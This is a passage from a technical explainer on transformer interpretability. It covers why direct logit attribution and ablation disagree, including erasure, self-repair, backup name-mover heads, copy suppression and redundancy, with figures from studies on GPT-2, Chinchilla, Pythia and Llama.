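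The size of the unit also matters, but less predictably. Single heads may have effects too small to measure, as in the image models, but larger units can combine heads with opposing effects. On Gemma's integration problems, zeroing the late heads that supported the written sign lowered the sign's lead by 1.64, and zeroing those that opposed it raised the lead by 1.85. Zeroing both kinds together lowered it by only 0.54, so testing only the whole group would have hidden most of their separate effects.

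The two methods are more likely to agree on components late in the network, but they don't always. In the study of sign errors, Llama's final MLP layer had an attribution of 3.06 on determinants, and removing its output along the sign direction lowered the lead by 1.79. For Phi-4's third-last MLP layer, the attribution was 1.72 and the drop was only 0.21. These attributions and ablation effects come from different examples, so the ratios are rough. Chinchilla's strongest head by attribution is in layer 40 of 80, so changing its output can also change the outputs of the layers in the second half of the network.

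Token position is the easiest condition to fix. Patching only the last token would remove one of the main mismatches from Nadaf's comparison, and taking the replacement activation from the worse answer's own last token would remove another. In models where an MLP layer comes last, that layer then provides a check on the experiment. Its ablation effect must equal its attribution minus the replacement's, apart from the change in normalisation, so a larger gap would point to a fault in the experiment.

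## Why can a component with a large attribution make little net difference?

Direct logit attribution gives a component full credit for the vector it writes, even if a later component cancels that vector before it reaches the output. It also gives full credit when the component writes the same vector on every prompt. Both problems affect an early attention head in GELU-4L, a small model. The head appears to favour the right word on some prompts, but the words in those prompts have almost no influence on what it writes.

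### Clearing space in the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to a computer's memory. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless another layer deletes it, and space is limited. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1.

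They therefore suggested that some components do "memory management", reading what an earlier layer wrote and writing its negative. They found some hints of this in the weights. Some MLP neurons had output weights that pointed almost directly against their input weights, and some heads attended mainly to the current token and reversed much of what they read there. But such a component might delete information only in certain cases, rather than clearing space in general.

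Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, call this process erasure and divide it into three steps:

1. A component writes a vector to the residual stream.
2. Later components read the vector and use it.
3. Another component reads the vector and writes its negative, which removes it from the stream.

Attribution scores still add up to the logit after erasure, because the original vector and its negative are both terms in the final sum. But it is wrong to treat one component's score as the amount it leaves in the output, because that assumes whatever the component writes stays in the stream until the end.

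### An early head and its erasers

To measure how much of a vector b is present in another vector a, Janiak and colleagues use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / (b · b).

Suppose a head writes b = (2, 0) and the residual stream is then (2, 3). The stream's dot product with b, divided by b · b, is 4/4 = 1, so the head's output is fully present. If a later component adds (−1.8, 1), the same ratio for that component's output is −0.9, and the stream's ratio drops to 0.1.

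GELU-4L has four layers with eight heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Janiak and colleagues ran it on 300 samples of its training text and tracked how long each component's output lasted. The most striking case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2, counting both from zero). The ratio for its output stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2.

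Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently counteracted L0H2's output. Together they removed a median of 91% of it. In a quarter of cases they overshot, removing more than 113%.

These ratios alone don't show that the six heads were reacting to L0H2, since the heads might write the same vectors without it. Janiak and colleagues therefore subtracted L0H2's output from the input that determines what the layer 2 heads copy, but left the heads' attention unchanged. The ratio after the layer 2 heads was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the removal depends on these heads reading L0H2's output.

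It is less clear why the model does this. An earlier version of the paper, by Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), included a further step in which later components or the unembedding use the cleared space, but left testing it to future work. They thought L0H2 resembled a head that carries information about token position. The model might remove such information to clear space, or because the information would otherwise push the output towards certain words for no good reason.

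### How erasure distorts attribution

Janiak and colleagues next compared the attribution of L0H2 with that of the six erasing heads, using the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading L0H2. The two attributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61. So for every 1 that L0H2 added to the logit difference, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average.

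The slope is smaller than the 91% removal might suggest, partly because it includes only what the six heads write against L0H2's output as a result of reading it, measured along the direction that separates two words. The 91% includes everything they write against that output, even the part that doesn't depend on reading it.

This relationship would have been hard to see in ordinary attribution scores. When Dao and colleagues used the erasing heads' whole output, the correlation was only −0.16, possibly because these heads also do many unrelated things. A researcher has to suspect a particular pair of components before this kind of test can find the erasure.

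### An attribution that ignores the prompt

To show how this could mislead someone, Janiak and colleagues looked for words whose unembedding vectors line up with L0H2's output. They then wrote four prompts that the model would complete with those words. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". GELU-4L's most likely next word was "bottom", with a logit 1.07 above that of "top".

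L0H2 has a significant attribution in favour of "bottom" here, but this does not show that the head helps to complete the contrast. Its attribution stayed about the same when its input was replaced with its input on 300 unrelated texts of the same length. The attributions of four other heads that scored highly on these prompts changed drastically under the same test.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 "does not directly contribute to the model predictions" on the four prompts. Whether this is right depends on the baseline that replaces L0H2's output. With the normalisation scale fixed, L0H2's direct effect equals its full attribution if the baseline is zero. If the baseline is L0H2's output on unrelated text, the direct effect is close to zero, because the two outputs have nearly the same attribution.

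L0H2 does add to the lead of "bottom" over "top", but it would presumably add about as much after "either on the bottom or on the", where the right answer is "top". Its contribution doesn't depend on the words of the prompt, and the erasing heads remove much of it.

The test with unrelated text establishes only the lack of dependence. It measures what L0H2 writes, not what happens to that vector afterwards, so a head whose output no later component erases could give the same result. The table uses made-up numbers to separate the two problems. It assumes that every head has an attribution of 1, that erasers remove 60% of a head's output where they are present, and that nothing else responds to the ablation.

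| What the head writes | Attribution | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same on every prompt, not erased | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same on every prompt, 60% erased | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Different on each prompt (average attribution 0), not erased | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different on each prompt (average attribution 0), 60% erased | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

As in the earlier toy model, erasure shrinks the effect of zero ablation, while mean ablation leaves a constant output unchanged. L0H2 is closest to the second row. But if its output depends on position, the average has to come from the same position in other texts, or mean ablation will also change the position information.

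In a real model, zeroing L0H2 could do much more damage than the table suggests. Layer 1 and the layer 2 heads can read its output before it disappears, and their own outputs may depend on it.

Constant contributions can also reach the output and be useful there. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes earlier work in which a few unusually large dimensions in the last layer always raised the logits of frequent tokens. This helps the model whenever the next token is common, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted that token on a particular prompt.

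### Correcting for constant and erased contributions

Janiak and colleagues recommend using varied prompts, especially ones with different correct answers. If a head raises the logit for "bottom" relative to "top" by a constant amount, that effect then averages out, as does a constant effect in favour of one name in the Mary and John task.

Another option is to average the head's attribution over a set of prompts and subtract that average from its attribution on the prompt being studied. As with mean ablation, the choice of prompts matters. If "bottom" were the right answer to all of them, the subtraction would also remove the contribution of a head that had computed the answer.

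Neither correction accounts for erasure. If a head promotes the right answer on every prompt and later heads erase 60% of what it writes, the first head's average attribution is still 1. Janiak and colleagues therefore also recommend combining attribution with activation patching, which includes how later components respond.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* suggests that a trained linear translation could in principle correct for later heads that cancel an earlier head's output. The translation could not fully correct for MLP layers, because they transform the residual stream nonlinearly.

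### Evidence from larger models

The experiments on GELU-4L concern one head in one very small model, and Janiak and colleagues leave open how far the result generalises. Larger models also write very large values into a handful of residual stream entries at a few tokens, usually including the first, and later remove them. In LLaMA2-7B the largest value is around 2,500, while a typical entry is about 0.2.

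*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these values in seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two early attention or MLP layers write them, and they stay almost unchanged through most of the network. Then one or a few layers near the end write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer writes them and the MLP in the second-to-last layer removes them.

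In between, the model depends heavily on them. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four of these entries to zero in LLaMA2-7B where they first appear. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the entries to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The values are therefore nearly constant, like a bias term.

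This dependence varies a lot between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Zeroing the values raised Mistral-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to about 26 million, but Phi-4's only from 6.08 to 6.23. Setting the values to their average instead left both models' perplexity unchanged.

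These huge values are a much stronger example of erasure than of misleading attribution, because they mostly occur at the first token and at punctuation. Researchers usually measure attribution at the last token of a prompt, where there may be no huge value to erase.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also looked for erasure across whole layers by comparing the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream it was added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, after an initial stretch, the outputs of most layers in the first half pointed against the stream, which they interpret as erasing features. This changed abruptly around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already in the stream. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern in Qwen-2.5 models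 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, where the change usually came 56% to 75% of the way through the layers.

This measure is much cruder than the projection ratio for a single head. It doesn't identify which component's output a layer is removing, or test whether the layer would write the same vector anyway. Csordás and colleagues also point out that a layer can erase old features and write new ones at the same time, and the comparison won't show the new ones.

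In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters and found neurons that respond only to a few forms of one word. One such neuron responds to "school", promotes words like "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses "school" itself. Over 80% of these neurons suppress the words that activate them.

Voita and colleagues see this as the model explicitly removing the current word to make room for a prediction of the next one. However, they identified the suppression by projecting each neuron's output onto the vocabulary, and a neuron that only made the model less likely to repeat a word would look the same in that projection. Telling the two apart would require a test like the one on GELU-4L, which checks how much of the word's original vector remains with and without the neuron.

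It is also unclear where in a network erasure is most common. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found that in later layers, most neurons have output weights that point at least slightly against one of their two sets of input weights. This seems to conflict with the finding that later layers mostly strengthen the stream. But weights show only what a neuron would do when active, and a few very active neurons can determine the direction of a whole layer's output.

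Attribution can underrate early layers, even if later layers often erase their output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that, in the model it examined, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 top-scoring components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29%. Despite any erasure, the early components had enough influence through later layers to matter almost as much as the late ones.

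## Why can removing an active component change so little?

Ablating a component may do little damage because a later component was already erasing most of the first one's output, or because later components start to supply what the ablation removed. Both are forms of self-repair, in which the rest of the model makes up for part of the loss. Self-repair was first found in GPT-2 small, in the heads that write "Mary" in the Mary and John task.

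### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to "Mary" from the last token and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. To check whether other heads also copy the name, they ablated all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated their path patching in the damaged model and found new heads writing the name directly. They picked the eight with the largest direct influence and called them backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of the clause.

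Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. They also measured each group of heads' direct contribution before and after the ablation. The "everything else" row is the total minus the heads' contributions.

| Direct contribution to Mary's lead | Normal run | Name movers ablated |
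|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Judging by these figures, the backup heads seem to account for only about half of the compensation, although Gong and colleagues credit them with keeping the answer intact. The backup heads' contribution rose by 1.1, while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.2. The 133 include the two heads that normally push against "Mary".

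Ablating the name movers and the backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven separate effects (0.67), but about half of Mary's lead remained.

Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups couldn't respond. The resulting drop was 0.57 larger than when the backups could respond. The backups' direct contribution would otherwise have grown by 1.1, so the rest of the model must have made up for about half of this loss too.

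The backup heads respond gradually, even to a partial loss of the name movers' outputs. When Gong and colleagues scaled those outputs down by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backups' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%.

### Compensation between layers

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair on a larger scale in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For every attention and MLP layer, they compared the layer's attribution with the effect of replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. The two measures correlated only weakly except in late layers, and the attribution was larger for most prompts and layers.

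In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 and recalculated the attribution of every later layer. Attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer's logit than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

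The compensatory effect is the summed change in all later layers' direct effects when a layer is ablated. In the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of what the ablated layer had contributed. The compensatory effect tracked the ablated layer's contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less, so the 92% is not evidence that other attention layers compensated. Increased contributions from other attention layers made up more of the response when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

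Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each step. The Chinchilla model also self-repairs but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, which would favour models that can work without it.

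### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment used a million tokens of the Pile and Pythia-1B, a model trained on that collection. They replaced each head's output with its output on other text and defined

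self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablation replaces its output with one that adds nothing. The direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. It was usually partial, so ablating a head still lowered the logit a little on average. It also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's whole direct effect, so that the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on many tokens, but these did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit when the head was ablated.

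This rules out a simple correction, such as assuming that every ablation effect is 30% of the true contribution. The 70% figure from McGrath and colleagues is an average over prompts in certain layers of one model.

The definition also combines repair and damage in one score. If a later component relied on the ablated head, its contribution falls, and this counts as negative self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" when the ablated head was helpful. A head with 0.3 of repair and 0.3 of breakage would score zero, the same as if no later component's contribution had changed.

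### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some of the heads that Rushing and Nanda found to be repaired were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer reads their output. Only the final normalisation could be responsible. For such a head, if σ is the normalisation scale in the normal run and σ′ the scale after the ablation,

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect.

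Ablating a head usually shortens the final vector, because a head's output tends to point the same way as the sum of all the others. The normalisation then enlarges every remaining contribution, which can offset part of the ablation's effect. This repair matters most when the logit is large, as do the errors in direct logit attribution.

The choice of replacement affects how often the scale shrinks. Rushing and Nanda studied one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it helped most. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

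Across many layers and models, the normalisation restored very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda calculated this figure only on the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw shares were often extreme. They point out that the figure could partly reflect rescaling outweighing the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases.

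They also sometimes describe the figure as 30% of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, or half of the repair, while 30% of the repair is 0.09. The calculation in their appendix supports reading the figure as 30% of the direct effect.

Researchers can remove this kind of repair by holding the normalisation scales at their original values during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers still produced about 80% of the backup heads' increase in importance, so rescaling explains little of that increase.

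### Suppression that stops

Erasure also produces self-repair, because a later component that erases a head's output has nothing left to erase when that head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and in this case no other component takes over the ablated head's role.

Part of the repair comes from individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, this layer has 11,008 neurons. When one late head was ablated, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In several of the models examined, the top repairing neurons normally suppressed the right token and did so less after the ablation, even when the MLP layer as a whole supported that token.

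The neurons responsible for the repair vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher has no fixed set to freeze to prevent the repair. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some adding to the repair and others working against it. The top few can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair, with the rest cancelling the excess.

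Attention heads can do the same thing. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that push against "Mary". They found that it has a similar role across ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", for example:

1. Earlier components predict "love", which has already appeared in the text.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
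3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by ablating everything else the head does. Copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

In the Mary and John task, the name movers predict "Mary". The head suppresses this prediction because "Mary" has already appeared, even though it is the right answer. Removing the name movers leaves the head much less to suppress, so "Mary" recovers some of its lead.

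McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating name movers. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total change. This helps explain why Gong and colleagues saw such a large recovery outside the documented backups, though the two studies' ablations differ too much to compare the results exactly.

Copy suppression can also hide the importance of a harmful head. If a researcher ablates only the first suppressing head, the copied word stays in the residual stream, and the second suppressing head, in layer 11, suppresses it more strongly. The researcher will therefore underestimate how much the first head lowers that word's logit.

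### Heads that start work

Backup heads differ from suppressing heads in how they respond to the name movers. McDougall and colleagues compared the heads' weights and found opposite patterns:

| Type of head | When name movers write "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers Mary's logit |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises Mary's logit |

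Ablating the name movers reverses both changes in attention, and each reversal favours "Mary". One backup, head 6 in layer 10, already gives "Mary" 29% of its attention in the normal run. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers raises this head's direct contribution from 0.07 to 0.21.

It is less clear what the backup heads detect. Unlike the suppressing heads, most of them do not seem to check whether "Mary" is already a strong prediction. McDougall and colleagues took the input that later heads use to direct their attention and removed only the part of the name movers' output that lies along Mary's unembedding vector. Most backup heads barely responded, so something else in the name movers' output must control them.

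In other models, the signal may also reach backup heads indirectly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied heads in Pythia that retrieve information from earlier text. Fully ablating these retrieval heads increased the direct contribution of selected backup heads. But removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads left the backups' average contribution unchanged or slightly lower. The backups therefore seem to depend on changes in other components too.

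Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads work on the same unfinished task in turn, an idea they call the iterative inference hypothesis. An early component might write a signal that a name is needed. The first capable head would supply the name and signal that the task is done, so later heads would do less. Ablating the first head would leave the task unfinished, and the next capable head would perform it. On this view, self-repair is a side effect of how the model normally divides work, and training need not have selected for robustness to damage.

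Some evidence supports this. On more general text, the "backup" heads sometimes move names even in runs where nothing has been removed. In the Mary and John task, these heads also start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers read. Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 Medium that writes less when they add its earlier output to its input, as if it were detecting that its task was done.

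The hypothesis can't explain every case. Rushing and Nanda informally observed no sign of repair for induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token. They suggest that a model may rely on dedicated heads for such basic tasks. Some other tasks may need several heads in a fixed sequence, which later layers can't easily repeat.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition already present in the undamaged model, from components it calls counterweights. On the Mary and John task, it found seven heads whose response varied with the size of the intervention as predicted, and all seven were counterweights. The gradual response of the backup heads is consistent with this explanation, as is the finding that name movers normally draw the backups' attention away from "Mary".

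This changes how we should interpret the small ablation effects, though they are still real. A model can seem to respond to damage when the ablation has only removed one of two opposing contributions that offset each other in every normal run.

### Self-repair and plain redundancy

A model can also give the same answer after an ablation even if no later component changes its output. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer.

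The table uses made-up numbers to compare four ways an answer could survive, or seem unaffected by, the loss of component A. It leaves out normalisation and uses zero ablation.

| What the model does | Attribution of A | Ablation effect of A | Mary's lead before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each write +2 | 2 | 2 | 4, then 2 |
| C writes +2 if it receives a signal from A or B, and both send one | 0 | 0 | 2, then 2 |
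| A writes +2, and a backup writes +2 only if A is gone | 2 | 0 | 2, then 2 |
| A writes +2, and an eraser writes −2 while A is present | 2 | 0 | 0, then 0 |

The first two rows are plain redundancy. In the first, "Mary" stays the top answer, so the loss is clearly visible in the logit difference but not in accuracy. In the second, both methods give A a score of zero, so comparing them reveals nothing. Only the last two rows show the pattern that McGrath and colleagues found, a large attribution with a small ablation effect.

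McGrath and colleagues use a similar pair of toy models to separate the last two cases. A backup preserves a useful answer when A is removed, whereas under complete erasure A added nothing to the final answer even before its removal. The gap between attribution and ablation is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to compare what the later components wrote before and after the ablation. A backup's contribution rises from near zero, while an eraser's rises from below zero towards zero.

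Redundancy also makes it hard to know when a list of important components is complete. Wang and colleagues proposed removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then checking that performance falls equally in both. In the example with two parallel circuits, a researcher who had found only one of them would see that circuit fail completely after the removal, while the full model still succeeded.

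Their own circuit of 26 heads, which includes the backups, passed this test when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's logit difference up to 3.09 away from the model's, a gap equal to 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit was evidently still missing some of the ways the model gets the answer.

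### Finding dormant backups

A backup that does nothing in a normal run poses a problem for both methods. Gong and colleagues prove that some scores cannot find it even in principle. In a simplified version of their example, q is 1 while the main heads work and 0 when they are ablated, b is 1 while the backup is present and 0 when it is ablated, and

Mary's lead = q + (1 − q) × b.

When q is 1, the lead is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero. A component that doesn't appear in the equation can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect. Any score based on these three measurements would then be the same for both. But when q is 0, the lead equals b, so the answer depends entirely on the backup.

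Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components that become more important once the main ones are gone. For each candidate head:

1. Ablate the candidate in the normal model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the name movers.
3. Ablate the candidate as well and measure how much the output changes from step 2.
4. Subtract the first change from the second.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the normal run. This measure includes effects on words other than "Mary" and "John", and ignores any shift that is the same for all tokens. The difference in step 4 captures the combined interactions between the candidate and all three name movers, so testing every pair is unnecessary.

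Gong and colleagues tested whether this score ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidate heads. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking would give 0.5.

| Score | Name movers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | Present | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score tested on the normal model | Present | 0.665 |
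| Ablation effect | Ablated | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both conditions | 0.941 |
| Change in direct logit contribution | Both conditions | 0.971 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers' | Present | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | Present | 0.96 |

The score of 0.665 comes from a gradient-based estimate of the ablation effect. Taking the difference in that estimate between the model with and without the name movers raised the score to 0.938. Most of the improvement therefore comes from this comparison, and little from how the method measures importance.

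The choice of heads to ablate also matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they ablated these sets instead of the name movers, the method found the backups less often than chance, with an average score of about 0.40.

The simplest method in the table did even better. It ablates the name movers, repeats direct logit attribution, and ranks heads by how much their contribution rose. However, the test favours measures of direct contribution, because Wang and colleagues originally chose the eight backups by their direct influence after the same kind of ablation. The method's top eight also repeatedly included the suppressing head in layer 10, because it cannot distinguish a head that suppresses "Mary" less from one that promotes it more.

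The scores in the last two rows use only the undamaged model, yet they do about as well as conditional co-ablation, so the proof doesn't settle what is possible in practice. They work partly because the real backups aren't fully dormant, and partly because they use information that the proof excludes. One score compares each head with the known name movers, and the other uses the position of the correct name.

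A ranking can score well overall and still be inaccurate at the top. Only four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest were documented backups, though some of the others may also be real backups. After the name movers were ablated, holding all eight heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.90, while holding the documented backups lowered it by 0.57.

The evidence is weaker outside this task. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with how much each head repaired, using four groups of ablated heads and three types of prompt for each group. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. Researchers also have to identify the main heads before they can use the method.

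### Does a repaired component matter?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect and complete self-repair is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for". It is irrelevant in that the model would give the same answer without it, but in a normal run the component, not its backup, writes the answer. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether responsibility lies with the original layer or with the layers that would have replaced it.

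They suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality may help, because it allows some other variables to be held fixed when testing whether something was a cause. For the three name mover heads, the measured effect depends heavily on what is held fixed. Ablating them causes a drop of 0.28 if everything else can respond, and about 0.85 if everything except the eight backups can. The drop is about 2.5 if no other component can respond and the normalisation scale is also fixed. All three figures are correct, but they measure the heads' effect under different conditions.

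Rushing and Nanda think this ambiguity matters less than it seems for many purposes. Someone looking for a circuit only has to decide which components belong in it, without measuring each one's exact contribution. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they would still stand out after losing much of their apparent effect. If a head has a direct effect of 3 and the model repairs 70% of it, ablating the head still has an effect of 0.9, well above the 0.05 of a weaker head.

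This defence relies on repair being partial and fairly even across components. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, and that uneven repair may put borderline components on the wrong side of the cut-off. McGrath and colleagues add that the most important components may be the most likely to be repaired, which would lower their ranking.

In the Mary and John task, the difference between name movers and backups is much smaller when measured by single ablation than by direct contribution. The average direct contribution is 0.84 for name movers and 0.07 for backups, a ratio of about 12. The average single-ablation effect is 0.10 for name movers and 0.05 for backups, a ratio of about 2. With a gap this small, a modest amount of noise could change the order.

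## Why do studies screen with one method and confirm with the other?

Researchers often rank all of a model's components by direct logit attribution and then ablate only the top few. One reason is that attribution is much faster. Nadaf timed both methods on an 8-billion-parameter reward model using a single high-end GPU. For one pair of answers, scoring every attention and MLP layer by attribution took about 10 seconds, while patching the same 64 layers one at a time took about 30 minutes.

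At those speeds, the roughly 695 pairs of answers in Nadaf's data would take about two hours to test by attribution and two weeks by patching. This is probably why Nadaf ran attribution on hundreds of pairs but patching on only one pair per category. Testing single heads would widen the gap. Attribution can score all 1,024 of the model's heads from one set of saved activations, whereas patching them one by one would take about eight hours per pair.

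The other reason is that the two methods are prone to different errors. A badly chosen replacement value can make an irrelevant component look important under ablation, but it can't raise the component's attribution, which is calculated from an unmodified run. When later components erase a component's output, that component can have a high attribution but little influence on the answer, and ablation will usually show this.

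A second test can remove most of the first test's false positives. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 heads matter for a behaviour, and attribution picks out 15 of them along with 5% of the other 980. Then 49 of its 64 candidates are wrong. If ablation confirms 12 of the 15 correct heads and 5% of the 49 wrong ones, 12 correct heads and about 2 wrong ones remain.

This calculation assumes that the two methods' errors are independent. If both use the same unrepresentative prompts, or the same poorly chosen wrong answer, that shared flaw can make a head pass both tests. The second test also can't recover the five heads that attribution missed.

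### The design step by step

Studies vary in how much of the design they carry out. A full version has six steps:

1. Split the prompts into one set for choosing components and another for testing them. Vary the correct answer within each set, so that a constant preference for one word averages out.
2. Run the model on the first set and rank all components by their average attribution.
3. Choose a cut-off before ablating anything. It can be a number of components or a share of the total contribution, like the 80% that Lieberum and colleagues used for Chinchilla.
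4. On the second set, ablate each candidate alone, then all of them together.
5. Do the same to control groups that match the candidates in number and layer, as Huang did, and ablate the candidates on unrelated tasks.
6. In each ablated run, recalculate the attributions of all the other components and compare them with the normal run.

The two sets of prompts guard against luck, since some of the top components will have scored high on the first set by chance.

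Comparing the joint ablation with the single ones shows how the candidate heads depend on each other. As in the model with six components, the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects if one head can replace another, and smaller if one uses another's output.

The last step, applying attribution to the ablated run, takes almost no extra compute because that run already produces every vector attribution needs. It shows whether an ablation had a small effect because other components added more to the logit than before.

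### Four possible outcomes

The table sets out what each combination of scores could mean, where "high" means clearly above matched controls.

| Attribution | Ablation effect | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The component writes the answer and the model depends on it, though it may do the same for many other tasks | Ablate it on unrelated tasks |
| High | Low | Later components erase its output or make up for its loss, or mean ablation leaves a constant output in place | Recalculate attributions after the ablation, and repeat with zero ablation |
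| Low | High | It supplies information to a later component, or the replacement value does harm of its own | Patch its routes to later components, and try another replacement |
| Low | Low | It plays no part, or it is a backup or one of several redundant inputs | Ablate the leading components first, then test it again |

Researchers who ablate only the components with the highest attributions will never find the cases in the last two rows. Their controls may occasionally include a component with a low attribution and a large ablation effect, but they are unlikely to notice it if they average over the controls.

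### Is the design circular?

Ablating heads that were chosen because they raise the answer's logit is informative because later components could respond to the ablation, and because the researcher can measure something other than the logit, such as the text the model writes. The check can look circular because, if the researcher uses zero ablation and nothing else in the model responds, the fall in the logit follows arithmetically from the heads' attributed contributions.

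*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* addresses this objection. It ranked heads by how much more they add to the answer's logit from the hidden sentence than from an equally long stretch of other text. The ranking took one run per question, and the ablations used 800 questions that were not used for the ranking. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores (overlap with the reference answer) for Qwen3-8B.

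| Heads ablated | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by contribution | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by contribution | 0.000 |
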